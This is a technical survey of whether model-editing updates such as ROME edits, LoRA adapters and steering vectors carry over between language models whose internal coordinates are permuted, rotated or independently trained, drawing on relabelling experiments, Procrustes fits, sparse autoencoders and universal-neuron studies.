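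In a gated model such as Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit may not follow the exact law when hidden activations are rescaled. Suppose again that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and that AlphaEdit removes the single largest direction, the first coordinate. If we divide the first hidden activation by 20 and multiply the matching column of $W$ by 20, the model's outputs stay the same, but the first entry of $C$ falls from 100 to 0.25. AlphaEdit now removes the second coordinate instead. The new edit may succeed as often as the old one, but it is not $Q\Delta_AT^{-1}$. Fang and colleagues also added their projection to several other editing methods with a single line of code, which improved those methods' editing scores by 28% on average. With the projection added, the exact law no longer holds for those methods in gated models either.

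ROME and MEMIT themselves also depend on the basis, to a smaller degree, through their search for the value vector. ROME uses Adam, which scales each coordinate separately, so its first step has equal length along every axis with a nonzero gradient. Plain gradient descent would follow the same path in either basis, because $Q$ rotates the gradient along with everything else. For a gradient of $(2,\,1)$, Adam's first step is in the direction $(1,\,1)$, up to sign. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient has coordinates of about $(0.7,\,2.1)$. Adam again steps equally along both axes, but in the old coordinates that step is in the direction $(1,\,0)$.

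Meng and colleagues use a high learning rate and stop the search once the loss is small enough, so two searches that start in different directions may not end at matching vectors, though both should end at a vector that makes the model answer "Rome". Sweeney shows that Adam's steps commute exactly with signed permutations, apart from rounding, so this mismatch does not arise for the symmetries of a model in its stored form. It arises only with general rotations, after someone has merged the gains into the weights.

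### Identical behaviour does not determine the map

Transporting an edit from A to B requires knowing $Q$ and $T$, while re-editing B does not. Whoever made B by rearranging A can look up these maps. Anyone else has to estimate them, and Sweeney proves that the models' behaviour is not enough to do so.

No rule can find the change of basis from A to B from B's input-output behaviour alone, even with access to every weight of A. To see why, apply another symmetry to B to get a third model, C′, which behaves identically to B but has a different basis. The rule would have to return the same map for B and C′, so the map would be wrong for at least one of them. Two models can therefore agree on every prompt and still need different update matrices for the same change of fact, and their outputs can't show how those matrices differ.

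Finding the maps between two models requires looking inside both. Theus and colleagues describe doing this by comparing the models' activations on the same texts, by comparing their weights directly, or by treating the maps as parameters and training them. When they compare weights, they fit one orthogonal matrix for the whole residual stream and one permutation for the hidden units of each MLP layer, in line with the symmetries above. Fitting an orthogonal matrix to carry one set of vectors as closely as possible onto another is called a Procrustes fit.

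A fitting procedure always returns some matrix, even when no exact one exists. Between model families the shapes already differ. The output projection has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns in GPT-2 XL, and 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns in Llama-2-7B, so nobody can add an update for one to the other as it stands. (This alone would not rule out a match. Theus and colleagues show that one can embed a model's residual stream in a wider one without changing what the model computes.)

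For two models of the same shape, the derivation assumes that they are the same function up to a symmetry. If so, a single pair $Q$ and $T$ maps every key, value and edit at a layer from one model to the other. Training does not guarantee this because, as Sweeney points out, two runs from different seeds can reach similar scores while computing somewhat different functions. In that case, there may be no $Q$ and $T$ for which the law holds exactly. How far real training runs depart from a symmetry has to be measured.

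## Experiments on models that differ only in basis

Two separately trained models differ in their basis and, to some degree, in what they compute, so either difference could cause a transfer between them to fail. Experimenters can isolate the effect of basis by using two versions of a single model. They train an update on the original, make a copy of the original with its residual coordinates shuffled and some of their signs flipped, and add the update to the copy. The copy computes the same function as the original, so any loss in the update's effect comes from the mismatched coordinates. Sweeney ran the most extensive set of these experiments.

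Relabelling changes nearly every weight matrix, and one mistake ruins the copy, so the outputs need checking first. Sweeney ran five short prompts through six language models and five random images through a vision model, before and after relabelling, and recorded the largest change in any logit, the raw score behind an output's probability. The largest across all the models was 0.000128, in Llama-2-7B-chat, which is rounding error. When Sweeney instead flipped the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2, which is not a valid relabelling because of the model's LayerNorm, logits changed by as much as 105.8.

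### A LoRA adapter in a relabelled model

The update in the main experiment came from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$, trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and adds their product to $W$. The trained matrices together are called an adapter. Sweeney used rank 16, so for a 1,536 × 1,536 weight matrix, $B$ and $A$ hold about 49,000 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A ROME update is a column times a row, and a rank-16 LoRA update is a sum of sixteen such products.

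Sweeney trained adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B to classify sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. Sweeney then inserted each adapter into a relabelled copy of its own model in three ways: unchanged, with its coordinates reordered without flipping any signs, and with the full signed permutation applied.

| Accuracy on SST-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
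|---|---|---|
| Original model with its adapter | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Relabelled model, no adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Adapter copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Adapter reordered, signs ignored | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Adapter reordered, signs included | 0.944 | 0.950 |

With the correct map, the adapter works as well on the relabelled model as it did on the original. The drop from 0.945 to 0.944 on Qwen is one sentence out of 872. Without the map, most of the benefit disappears, even though the relabelled model is as capable as the original and the adapter is unchanged. A basis mismatch alone is therefore enough to break a weight update.

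Sweeney didn't train a fresh adapter on the relabelled model, which would have been the counterpart of re-editing. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) shows that relabelling a model and then training an adapter gives the same update as training first and relabelling afterwards, provided that the data order, starting values and other random choices match. The paper proves this for signed permutations inside attention heads. It stops at signed permutations because the training algorithm scales each coordinate separately, as also happens in ROME's search for the value vector. This suggests that the relabelled model is no harder to adapt, and that ordinary training would find the different matrix it needs.

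The copied adapter still kept 23% of its gain on Qwen and 14% on TinyLlama. On TinyLlama, the retained gain is six of the 200 test sentences, which may be luck. On Qwen, it is about 85 of 872, too many to be explained by the choice of test sentences. The Qwen result could still depend on the particular relabelling, since Sweeney reports one random relabelling and one training run for each model.

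Two features of the experiment may explain the remainder. First, relabelling the residual stream disturbs only one side of each adapter matrix. In a layer that reads from the stream, the copied adapter responds to the wrong inputs but still produces outputs in the right coordinates. Second, SST-2 has only two possible answers, and the unadapted Qwen scores barely better than chance. If it gives the same label to nearly every sentence, a disturbance that shifts the balance between the labels could raise its accuracy without transferring anything about sentiment. This is a guess, and a random matrix of the same size would have been a useful control. A fact edit is less likely to succeed by chance, at least when the model has to write out its answer, because few random disturbances will make it produce "Rome".

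### The cost of ignoring signs

On Qwen, putting the coordinates in the right order without their signs was worse than leaving them scrambled. This looks less odd in light of the expected squared error, which is twice the update's own squared size. To see where that figure comes from, let $m_j$ be the part of the update that belongs to residual coordinate $j$, after reordering. The correct update contains $m_j$ if the coordinate kept its sign and $-m_j$ if it was flipped. Using $m_j$ throughout gives no error in the first case and an error of $2m_j$ in the second, whose squared size is $4\|m_j\|^2$. When each sign is positive or negative with equal probability, the expected total is

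$$\sum_j\Big(\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot4\|m_j\|^2\Big)=2\sum_j\|m_j\|^2=2\|\Delta\|^2$$

Leaving out the update would give an error of only $\|\Delta\|^2$, so by this measure a reordered adapter with unknown signs is worse than no adapter.

The unchanged copy has the same expected error, so correcting the order doesn't reduce it unless the signs are also correct. This fits the scores, where the reordered adapter did worse than the unchanged copy on Qwen and better on TinyLlama. However, squared error in the weights is only a rough guide to accuracy, and on TinyLlama both faulty versions still scored higher than the model with no adapter.

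### Recovering a hidden relabelling

Sweeney drew the relabelling at random and therefore knew it. Someone given only the two models has to find it from their activations, because their outputs are identical.

The standard approach is to run the same texts through both models, correlate every residual coordinate of one with every coordinate of the other, and use an assignment algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total correlation. This works if the relabelling only reorders coordinates, because each coordinate then correlates perfectly with its true partner. But a coordinate whose sign has flipped has a correlation of −1 with its true partner, so maximizing total correlation rules out the correct match. The algorithm instead pairs flipped coordinates with one another's partners. With random signs, about half of all coordinates are flipped, so about half of the pairing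 is wrong however much text is used.

The remedy is to match coordinates on the absolute value of their correlation, then take the sign from the correlation. Sweeney tested this on relabelled copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B-chat, using 30 short texts. Matching on the signed correlation found between 49.4% and 49.9% of the true partners, while matching on the absolute value found 100% of the partners and their signs in all three models. On TinyLlama, 22 tokens of text were enough to identify all 2,048 coordinates. In the LoRA experiment, a map fitted this way gave the same accuracies as the recorded map.

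This success depends on every coordinate having an exact counterpart, and even a little further training makes the counterparts harder to find. Sweeney relabelled two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B and then fine-tuned them on different data for 200 steps. Sign-aware matching recovered 41% of the coordinates from 270 tokens and 99% from 7,873 tokens. The correspondence survived fine-tuning, but the activations no longer matched closely enough to recover most of it from a few sentences.

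### Relabelling the hidden units

Relabelling the residual stream does not change the hidden activations of any MLP layer, and ROME uses those activations as its keys. The LoRA experiment therefore does not test the key side of an edit. Changing the keys requires reordering the hidden units.

Sweeney did this in an audit of knowledge neurons. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced these in an earlier attempt to locate facts in MLP layers. For a given fact, the method gradually raises one hidden unit's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responds along the way. Units whose total exceeds a threshold count as the fact's knowledge neurons. In BERT, a language model that fills in masked words, the method attributes the link between Ireland and Dublin to unit 2141 of layer 9 and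 unit 1122 of layer 10.

Sweeney reordered BERT's hidden units and ran the search again. The output of the MLP layers changed by no more than 0.00003, but none of the neuron numbers found for a fact matched the old list until Sweeney mapped them back. Three similar audits, which relabelled the residual stream of other models, gave the same result. This result is close to a mathematical certainty, so the audit mainly confirms that the software works correctly. But it also means that if a paper reports that unit 2141 helps to store Ireland's capital, someone who suppresses unit 2141 in a reordered BERT will suppress an unrelated unit.

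### Merging relabelled models

Research on model merging has found larger effects, though with a different kind of test. To merge two models fine-tuned from the same base, one subtracts the base's weights from each and adds both differences to the base. *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) proposes a defence to stop people from merging published models without permission. It reorders the hidden units of each MLP layer, choosing the order that moves the weights furthest from the base, and rescales the attention heads in a way that cancels out. The protected model works as before. When a protected Llama 2 model that had learned to recognise emotions in text was merged with another Llama 2 model, its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 21.4%. In a vision model, merged accuracy fell from 84.1% to 7.1%, then recovered to 80.3% when the researchers undid the reordering by aligning the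 protected weights with the public base model.

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, independently found the same collapse and near-complete recovery. They attribute the severity of the collapse to the size of the base weights, which in the model they measured were two to three orders of magnitude larger than the changes made by fine-tuning. Subtracting the base in its old order from a reordered model therefore leaves a difference that consists almost entirely of scrambled base weights. Adding this difference to another model breaks it, whatever happens to the small part that fine-tuning contributed, so the collapse is poor evidence about edits. In the LoRA experiment, the relabelled model stays intact and only the small update is out of place, so accuracy falls only towards that of the unadapted model.

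Merging experiments show that an alignment without signs can be worse than no alignment. Sweeney made a relabelled copy of Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned it on code for 50 steps, blended its weights with the original's in various proportions, and measured how far the loss of the blends rose above a straight line between the two endpoints. The peak was 6.14 with no alignment, 7.69 with the correct order but no signs, and 0.00 with both the correct order and the signs. Averaging a weight with its negative gives zero, so an unsigned alignment erases about half of the coordinates it matches.

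### What a relabelling test of ROME would measure

None of these experiments transferred a ROME or MEMIT edit between models, and no published relabelling test appears to have done so. The closest is a test of steering vectors, also by Sweeney. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the residual stream while the model runs, to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. ROME's column factor is added to the residual stream in the same way, except that the row factor restricts it to tokens that mention the subject.

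Sweeney extracted vectors for positive sentiment, flattery and refusal from TinyLlama and used the correct signed permutation to move them into a relabelled copy of the model. Their effects matched those of the originals to within 0.00003 log-probability per token on average, although the ten largest coordinates of each vector had almost entirely different indices in the copy. The test confirms that such vectors transport exactly under the correct permutation. Sweeney did not measure the effect of a vector copied unchanged, so the test can't show how badly an unchanged copy of ROME's column factor would perform.

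Suppose someone computes the Eiffel Tower edit on Qwen2.5-1.5B and copies it into a version with a relabelled residual stream. The keys are the same in both models, so the transformation law predicts that the edit will still apply at full strength to the tower and hardly at all to other subjects. But the vector it adds is in the old coordinates, and the chance overlap estimated earlier for GPT-2 XL is about 0.026 for Qwen's 1,536 coordinates. The copy should therefore have less than a thirtieth of the intended effect, and should be as likely to push the model away from "Rome" as towards it. If the experimenter reorders the hidden units instead, the copied edit adds the right vector but applies it to the tower only as strongly as the chance overlap between keys allows. Applying the full signed permutation to the edit in the first case, or the matching reordering in the second, should restore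 the source model's score almost exactly.

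## Comparisons of independently trained models

Sweeney made the relabelled copies by applying a map, so a correct map was certain to exist. There may be no such map between two models trained from different seeds, so researchers have to measure how closely any residual map $Q$ and key maps $T$ relate them. They need to test the residual stream, which determines the value side of an edit, separately from the hidden units, which determine the key side.

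### Nine seeds of Pythia-70m

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the boldest claim about the residual stream, that models trained from different seeds compute the same function in bases that differ by a random rotation. McCann used the nine versions of Pythia-70m that EleutherAI has published, each trained on the same text from a different seed. The model has six layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. McCann compared eight versions with the ninth, the reference, at seven points: before the first layer and after each of the six.

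The comparison relies on sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for breaking activations into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a residual vector $h$ from a long list of features $f$, of which only a few should be active at once:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(h-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}f+b$$

Each row of the encoder $W_{enc}$ detects one feature, and the corresponding column of the decoder $W_{dec}$ is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction. An autoencoder for Pythia-70m has eight features per coordinate, or 4,096 in total. Its score is the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always outputting the average vector, and negative for anything worse.

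McCann trained an autoencoder on the reference model and applied it to the other seeds. The average score ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 across the seven points, and it was negative after the third layer and at every later point. McCann then ran the same text through both models, fitted one orthogonal matrix $R$ to map the second model's activations onto the first's (a Procrustes fit), and applied the autoencoder to the rotated activations. The scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

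A tool built in the coordinates of a model trained from one seed fails in a model trained from another, but a single rotation makes it work without retraining. The transformation law predicts this pattern for the value side of an edit.

### How random the rotation is

McCann goes further and argues that $R$ behaves like a draw from the uniform distribution over all rotations. One piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix, which averaged 31.99 over the 56 combinations of model and layer. For any orthogonal matrix in $d$ dimensions,

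$$\|R-I\|^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}\,R$$

The trace of a large random rotation is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1, so the distance for $d=512$ should be about $\sqrt{1024}=32.00$. The measured distance is very close to this, but a random reordering of the coordinates would match nearly as well. On average it leaves one coordinate in place, which gives a trace of 1 and a distance of 31.97. The match therefore shows only that a coordinate in one model has no special relation to the coordinate with the same number in the other.

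McCann also compared the eigenvalues of $R$ with those of random rotations and found no detectable difference. A random reordering of the coordinates would probably give the same result, since each cycle of $m$ coordinates contributes $m$ eigenvalues spaced evenly around the unit circle.

The distance from the best map to the nearest permutation is more informative. It would be 0 if the models differed only in the order of their coordinates, and about 23 if half of the signs had also flipped. McCann measured 29.6, so the best map between these models mixes coordinates rather than only reordering them and flipping signs.

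That bears on the privileged basis that Anthropic's researchers reported, in which some residual coordinates stand out. If training strongly favoured the coordinate axes, models trained from two seeds should be related by something close to a permutation, and they aren't. There may still be a weak effect. A uniformly random rotation of this size should lie nearly 29.8 from its nearest permutation, so 29.6 is slightly closer than expected by chance, which could mean that a handful of the 512 coordinates do have counterparts. Sweeney found a similar excess between Qwen2-1.5B and a descendant of Qwen2.5. On a scale where 1 means an exact signed permutation, the fitted map scored 0.110, compared with a chance level of 0.088.

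Unaligned bases are expected, because nothing makes two training runs use the same axes. A rotation $R$ fitted between two unrelated sets of activations would also look random, so the randomness of $R$ is not evidence that the two models match after rotation. The claim that they match depends on the recovered scores.

### What the recovered scores measure

Explained variance is a lenient test here because it measures how well the autoencoder reproduces the rotated vectors, not how close those vectors are to the reference model's own vectors for the same tokens. An autoencoder might accurately reproduce a vector that is wrong for its token.

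The test is lenient, as a baseline from McCann's second set of experiments shows. These experiments used toy transformers with about 104,000 parameters that read strings of brackets. McCann fed the toy model's autoencoders random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the noise scored between 0.94 and 0.98. Activations from another seed scored between 0.976 and 0.990 after rotation. McCann cites the noise to show how badly the unrotated activations do, but it also shows that a rotation could restore nearly all of the score by lining up the directions of greatest variance, even if no individual features corresponded.

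A stricter test is whether the same features become active on the same tokens. McCann ran one text through the reference model and a model trained from another seed, passed both sets of activations through the reference autoencoder, and correlated each feature's activity across the two. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 without the rotation, depending on the layer, and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%. The rotation clearly recovers a real correspondence between the models, but many features still behave differently. McCann attributes this to a smaller difference that no rotation can remove.

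### A decoder result that contradicts the rotation

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and matched every decoder column in one to the most similar column in the other. In the middle layers, at least 99% of these pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average was between 0.91 and 0.93. McCann presents this as a puzzle that the rotation solves, because the decoders match and only the encoders use a rotated frame.

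A rotation of the residual stream turns the decoder directions along with everything else, though. If a feature points along $u$ in one seed, the same feature points along $R^{-1}u$ in the other, and for a random $R$ that is a random direction. The best match for a random direction among 4,096 others in 512 dimensions has a cosine of roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\ln 4096}}{\sqrt{512}}\approx 0.18$$

A cosine above 0.9 is impossible. The high cosines and the random rotation can't both describe features learned from the two models.

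A likely explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights. Their decoder columns would then have been identical before training, and would still be similar afterwards if training moved them only a little. Two columns that drifted independently from a common start would each need a cosine of about 0.96 with that start to end with a cosine of 0.92 between them. The paper does not state whether the autoencoders shared an initialisation. McCann has released the code, so anyone can check by retraining with different starting weights or by testing whether matched features have the same index in both autoencoders.

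Other work alone makes a 99% match between separate autoencoders look implausible. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that autoencoders trained on the same data learn mostly different features when only their seeds differ. These findings weaken the argument that autoencoder features have so far looked universal only because researchers compared decoders. They don't undermine the rotation itself, which McCann fitted to the models' activations without using an autoencoder.

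### Steering vectors and the claim about ROME

McCann also copied three steering vectors, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, from layer 3 of the reference Pythia model to models trained from other seeds, without correcting for the rotation. McCann reports that all three transferred in an "inverted" way at every strength tested. McCann's summary post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, explains that inversion in the toy model means steering in the opposite direction.

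The Pythia measurement can't show a reversal because it is a KL divergence, which measures how much a model's predictions changed but not whether the text became more positive or more negative. The copied vectors changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the reference model's. A random rotation doesn't predict a reversal either, because any remaining intended effect is equally likely to have the right or wrong sign, as with a copied edit.

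The extra disturbance may still matter for copied edits, because the earlier estimate for GPT-2 XL covered only the push towards the new fact, not side effects. If a foreign residual vector disrupts predictions several times more than a native one, a copied edit could do noticeable harm on any token where its row factor responds. McCann proposes rotating the vector first, but the paper gives no measurements of rotated steering vectors on Pythia.

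ROME-style editing takes its measurements on the model being edited, so a fresh run does not assume a coordinate frame shared across runs, contrary to what the paper says. Only copying the finished matrix into another model makes that assumption. The post adds that edits of this kind, unlike steering vectors, fail to transfer even after the rotation. McCann did not run ROME or MEMIT on any model, and the toy transformers contain no facts to edit. The prediction is still reasonable, because an edit to $W$ needs both $Q$ and $T$, and the rotation fitted to the residual stream supplies only $Q$.

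### Matching the weights of the toy models

The toy models allow a more direct test because they are small enough to search for a symmetry that maps one model's weights onto another's. McCann trained five of them to label brackets by type, depth and validity. All five shared the same frozen input and output weights, so only the interior could vary. Their outputs were nearly identical, with a KL divergence below 0.0001 for three of the four pairs compared.

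The search tried reordering attention heads and hidden units, rescaling hidden units, rotating within each head and rotating the residual stream. If a pair were related by an exact symmetry, the error after a perfect search would be zero. McCann had set a threshold of 0.001 for the mean squared error per entry in the worst-matching matrix. The lowest errors for the four pairs were between 0.264 and 0.298, and the mismatch was concentrated in the input and output projections of the second MLP layer. When all five models had their own input and output weights, the error grew to between 6.8 and 8.6, mostly in the output weights.

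The value of 0.28 is an upper limit on the real mismatch, because McCann's search was not exhaustive and failed to reach the minimum in at least one case. When McCann minimised the weight error and the activation error together, both came out worse than when the search minimised the weight error alone. A true minimum of the combined error could not be worse on both counts, because the earlier solution was still available. McCann's conclusion that models trained from different seeds differ structurally may well be true, but the search does not establish it.

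The size of the error is also hard to interpret, because some attention heads in these models have almost no effect on the output. Training therefore doesn't push their weights to agree across models, and McCann notes that these heads account for a substantial part of the discrepancy. However, functional evidence also suggests that the models differ. McCann measured how much the loss rose when each of ten components was disabled, and the results for one seed correlated only 0.52 to 0.69 with those for another after alignment.

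### Direct fits between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5

Sweeney measured how well one model's residual vectors predict another's, which McCann's autoencoder scores don't measure. The models were Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have the same width but come from separate pretraining runs. Sweeney collected 70,656 residual vectors from Wikipedia text at three depths, fitted several kinds of map from one model to the other, and tested them on the same number of vectors from different text. The tests used $R^2$, the share of variation in the second model's activations that the mapped activations account for.

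Sweeney standardised the coordinates, so the two models' vectors have about the same total size. For any map that preserves lengths, $R^2$ is then approximately $2c-1$, where $c$ is the overall cosine between mapped and actual activations. The last column of the table converts Sweeney's scores using this relation.

| Map from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Held-out $R^2$ | Implied cosine $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (coordinates left as they are) | −0.971 | 0.01 |
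| Permutation | −0.742 | 0.13 |
| Signed permutation | −0.722 | 0.14 |
| Orthogonal map | 0.146 | 0.57 |
| Ridge regression | 0.467 | not applicable |

Without a map between the models, the cosine is close to zero. This is the best available measurement of the mismatch a copied edit would have on the value side, and it agrees with the earlier estimate's assumption that directions are unrelated in GPT-2 XL. Permuting the coordinates barely helps, even with sign flips, although signed permutations are the only orthogonal symmetries these models have in their stored form. A general orthogonal map does much better but is still far from exact.

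Ridge regression allows any linear map and penalises large entries. Part of its advantage over the orthogonal map comes from being able to shrink its predictions, which reduces error when the match is imperfect. Multiplying the orthogonal map's output by 0.57 would raise its $R^2$ to about $0.57^2=0.33$, still below ridge regression's 0.467. So the two models are linearly related, and part of that relation is not a rotation, but no linear map could predict even half of the variation in Qwen2.5's activations from Qwen2's.

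These numbers look much worse than McCann's 0.85 to 0.99, but the studies differ in several ways. Qwen2.5 is a later generation trained on more data, whereas the Pythia models differ only in their seeds. Sweeney gave every coordinate equal weight, while explained variance on raw activations depends mostly on the few directions that vary most. An autoencoder can also reconstruct a vector that is wrong for its token. The feature correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 in Pythia are a fairer comparison, and they also indicate partial agreement.

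Very large activation values can make a fit overstate or understate the similarity between two models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5-base, a Google model of a different design. The trained models scored 0.11 to 0.12 on a Procrustes measure of similarity in their middle layers, while untrained versions with random weights scored 0.95. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a small number of activation dimensions with enormous values, which dominate a squared error and are more extreme in trained models. A measure based only on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours gave the sensible order, with scores of 0.18 to 0.30 for trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for untrained ones.

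Sweeney also looked for individual coordinates with a stable counterpart in the other model. A pair passed the test only if the coordinate had the same partner, with the same sign, on Wikipedia text, mathematics problems and code. This was true of 28 of 896 coordinates between the 0.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and 10 of 2,048 between two separate pretraining runs of TinyLlama. For the ten Qwen pairs with a negative sign, Sweeney pushed the coordinate in one model and its partner in the other by eight standard deviations and compared the changes in the models' outputs. The changes correlated at 0.185 when the fitted sign was applied and −0.010 when it was not. The counterparts are therefore real, but they are few and their effects are only loosely similar.

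The same study includes one experiment on independently trained models. Sweeney trained two models with 10 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text from different starting weights, then repeated the blending test described earlier for relabelled copies of Llama-2-7B. The peak rise in loss was 1.68 without alignment, 0.66 after a fitted permutation of the residual coordinates and 0.42 after a fitted signed permutation. The signed permutation removed 75% of the rise between these two models, whereas it had removed all of it between relabelled copies. The models were tiny and trained for only 1,000 steps, so the figure may not hold for larger ones.

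### Features and probes shared across model families

Activation vectors from two models may match only partly under a linear map, even when particular features match closely. The clearest example is a linear probe, a direction $w$ chosen so that $w\cdot h$ is high for one kind of text and low for another. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, transferred probes among six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. For each pair of models, they fitted a Procrustes map on 600 unlabeled neutral sentences and used it to transfer the probe.

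The transferred probes did almost as well as probes trained on the target model (native probes). On the XSTest collection, they ranked a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one 97% of the time, compared with 98% for native probes. On the tasks that depended only on the prompt, they kept between 94% and 99.5% of the native probes' advantage over chance. Transfer was weaker for truthfulness (86%) and for predicting whether the target model would give in to a user's opinion, which depends on that model's behavior as well as the prompt.

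Alpman and Altun also found that ridge regression and neural networks predicted the target model's activations more accurately than the rotation did, but transferred the probes less well because they shrank some directions far more than others. Ridge regression's higher $R^2$ between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 is therefore not a reason to prefer it for transferring a single direction, such as the column factor of a ROME update.

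However, a probe only reads the residual stream, while an edit writes to it, so a mapping accurate enough for a probe may not be accurate enough for an edit. Suppose a mapped direction has a cosine of 0.57 with the correct one, the overall figure for the two Qwen models. A probe along the mapped direction can still rank prompts well if the part that points elsewhere picks up little noise. But if an edit adds a vector of length 1 in that direction, the vector has a component of length 0.57 along the correct direction and one of length 0.82 perpendicular to it. Alpman and Altun restricted their study to reading because, in preliminary experiments, writing rotated states or weights back into the target model had failed the criteria they had set in advance.

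Cárdenas Piepereit found the same gap between predicting hidden states and affecting output with a more flexible map, training a small neural network to predict one model's hidden state for a question from another's. For three pairs drawn from Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, the predicted state was closest to that of the correct question, out of 20, in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the predicted states into the target models while they generated text. In Phi-3-mini, the output matched the source question in 23.3% of trials, compared with 0% when the inserted state came from a different question. Neither pair with Mistral-7B as the target showed any effect, although the map from Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B predicted states best, at 50%. With 30 trials per pair, the positive result is modest.

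There is also evidence that models can share features without their activations being related by a rotation. Ognev and colleagues trained one autoencoder on four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 series. All four models shared one list of features, but each had its own encoder and decoder, and so its own direction for every feature. The shared autoencoder retained 96.6% of the explained variance of autoencoders trained separately for each model. The features active in one model could also be used to reconstruct another model's activations, and this worked better than the best linear map with an offset for all twelve ordered pairs. These results show that one set of features can describe several models, with different directions in each. They don't prove that the models would have settled on the same features without a reward for agreement,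 which the training provided directly.

Such results give interpretability researchers a reason to study what stays constant across models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) argues for this and draws a parallel with control theory, where systems with different internal equations can have identical observable behaviour. A weight edit, however, has to specify directions in one particular model, so it can't be expressed only in terms of what stays constant.

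### Universal neurons and the key side

Comparing MLP hidden units is a sharper test than comparing residual streams. The only symmetries of a GELU layer such as GPT-2's are permutations of its hidden units, so if two models trained from different seeds differed only by a symmetry, their hidden units would match one to one, with perfectly correlated activations.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models that others had trained in two sizes, with five random seeds per size. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and, for every neuron in one seed, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. Because so large a search would find some correlation by chance, they computed a baseline by replacing the other seed's neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer and searching again. They counted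 a neuron as universal if its best correlation, averaged over the four other seeds, exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%, compared with 4.2% in the small GPT-2 and 1.3% in Pythia-160m. The threshold is arbitrary, as the authors acknowledge, and a neuron just below it may still have a rough counterpart. But an exact symmetry would give every neuron a correlation of 1, and the results were far from that. GPT-2 models trained from different seeds are therefore not relabelled copies of one another. This is consistent with McCann's search on the toy models, which left the largest mismatch in the MLP weights.

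The baseline also shows that the matching neurons were not found by chance in the search. They correlate much better with single neurons in the other seed than with mixtures of neurons, as expected if the nonlinearity makes individual hidden units meaningful. The architecture gives these units a privileged basis, whereas any privileged basis in the residual stream is a by-product of training. Match quality also varied little between seeds, with a neuron's best correlation on average only 0.05 higher in the best-matching seed than in the worst. Best-matching neurons tended to lie in the same layer of both models, which suggests that a layer suitable for editing in one seed is probably a reasonable choice in another.

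*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and become more common, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint. Although universal neurons are few, disabling them noticeably worsened the models' predictions, with the largest effect in the first layer.

Universal neurons, which have close counterparts in independently trained models, would probably do little to help a copied ROME edit. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active. ROME favours directions that ordinary text uses lightly, so a universal neuron that responded to the Eiffel Tower could have a disproportionately large entry in the edit's row factor. But the universal neurons they describe respond to letters, to a comma before the current token,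 to position in the text or to broad contexts such as medicine, while others suppress years or adjust the model's confidence. Nothing suggests that they single out individual landmarks. Reordering the row factor with the best available pairing of neurons would therefore match only a few percent of its entries closely, and the rest would be guesses.

A key map can be useful without being a permutation, however. ROME changes only $W$, which comes after the nonlinearity, so transporting an edit requires a linear map from A's keys to B's keys. This map could mix hidden units freely and need not commute with GELU. Gurnee and colleagues cite work on vision models in which two networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces with different basis vectors. In that situation, a dense map succeeds where a one-to-one pairing fails. Correlations between single neurons can't show how good the best dense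 map would be. Fitting one for GPT-2 XL would mean estimating about 41 million entries from the activations of both models. The edit itself needs only one new key and one second-moment matrix from B, and anyone who can run B to fit the map can measure those directly.

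## Edits and updates within one lineage of models

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model's weights and changes them in small steps. The new model therefore begins with its parent's axes, and nothing in ordinary training favors swapping two coordinates or flipping a sign. If mismatched bases stop updates from working in other models, updates should transfer much better within a lineage (a base model and the models trained further from its weights) than between models trained from different seeds.

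### How many coordinates stay in place

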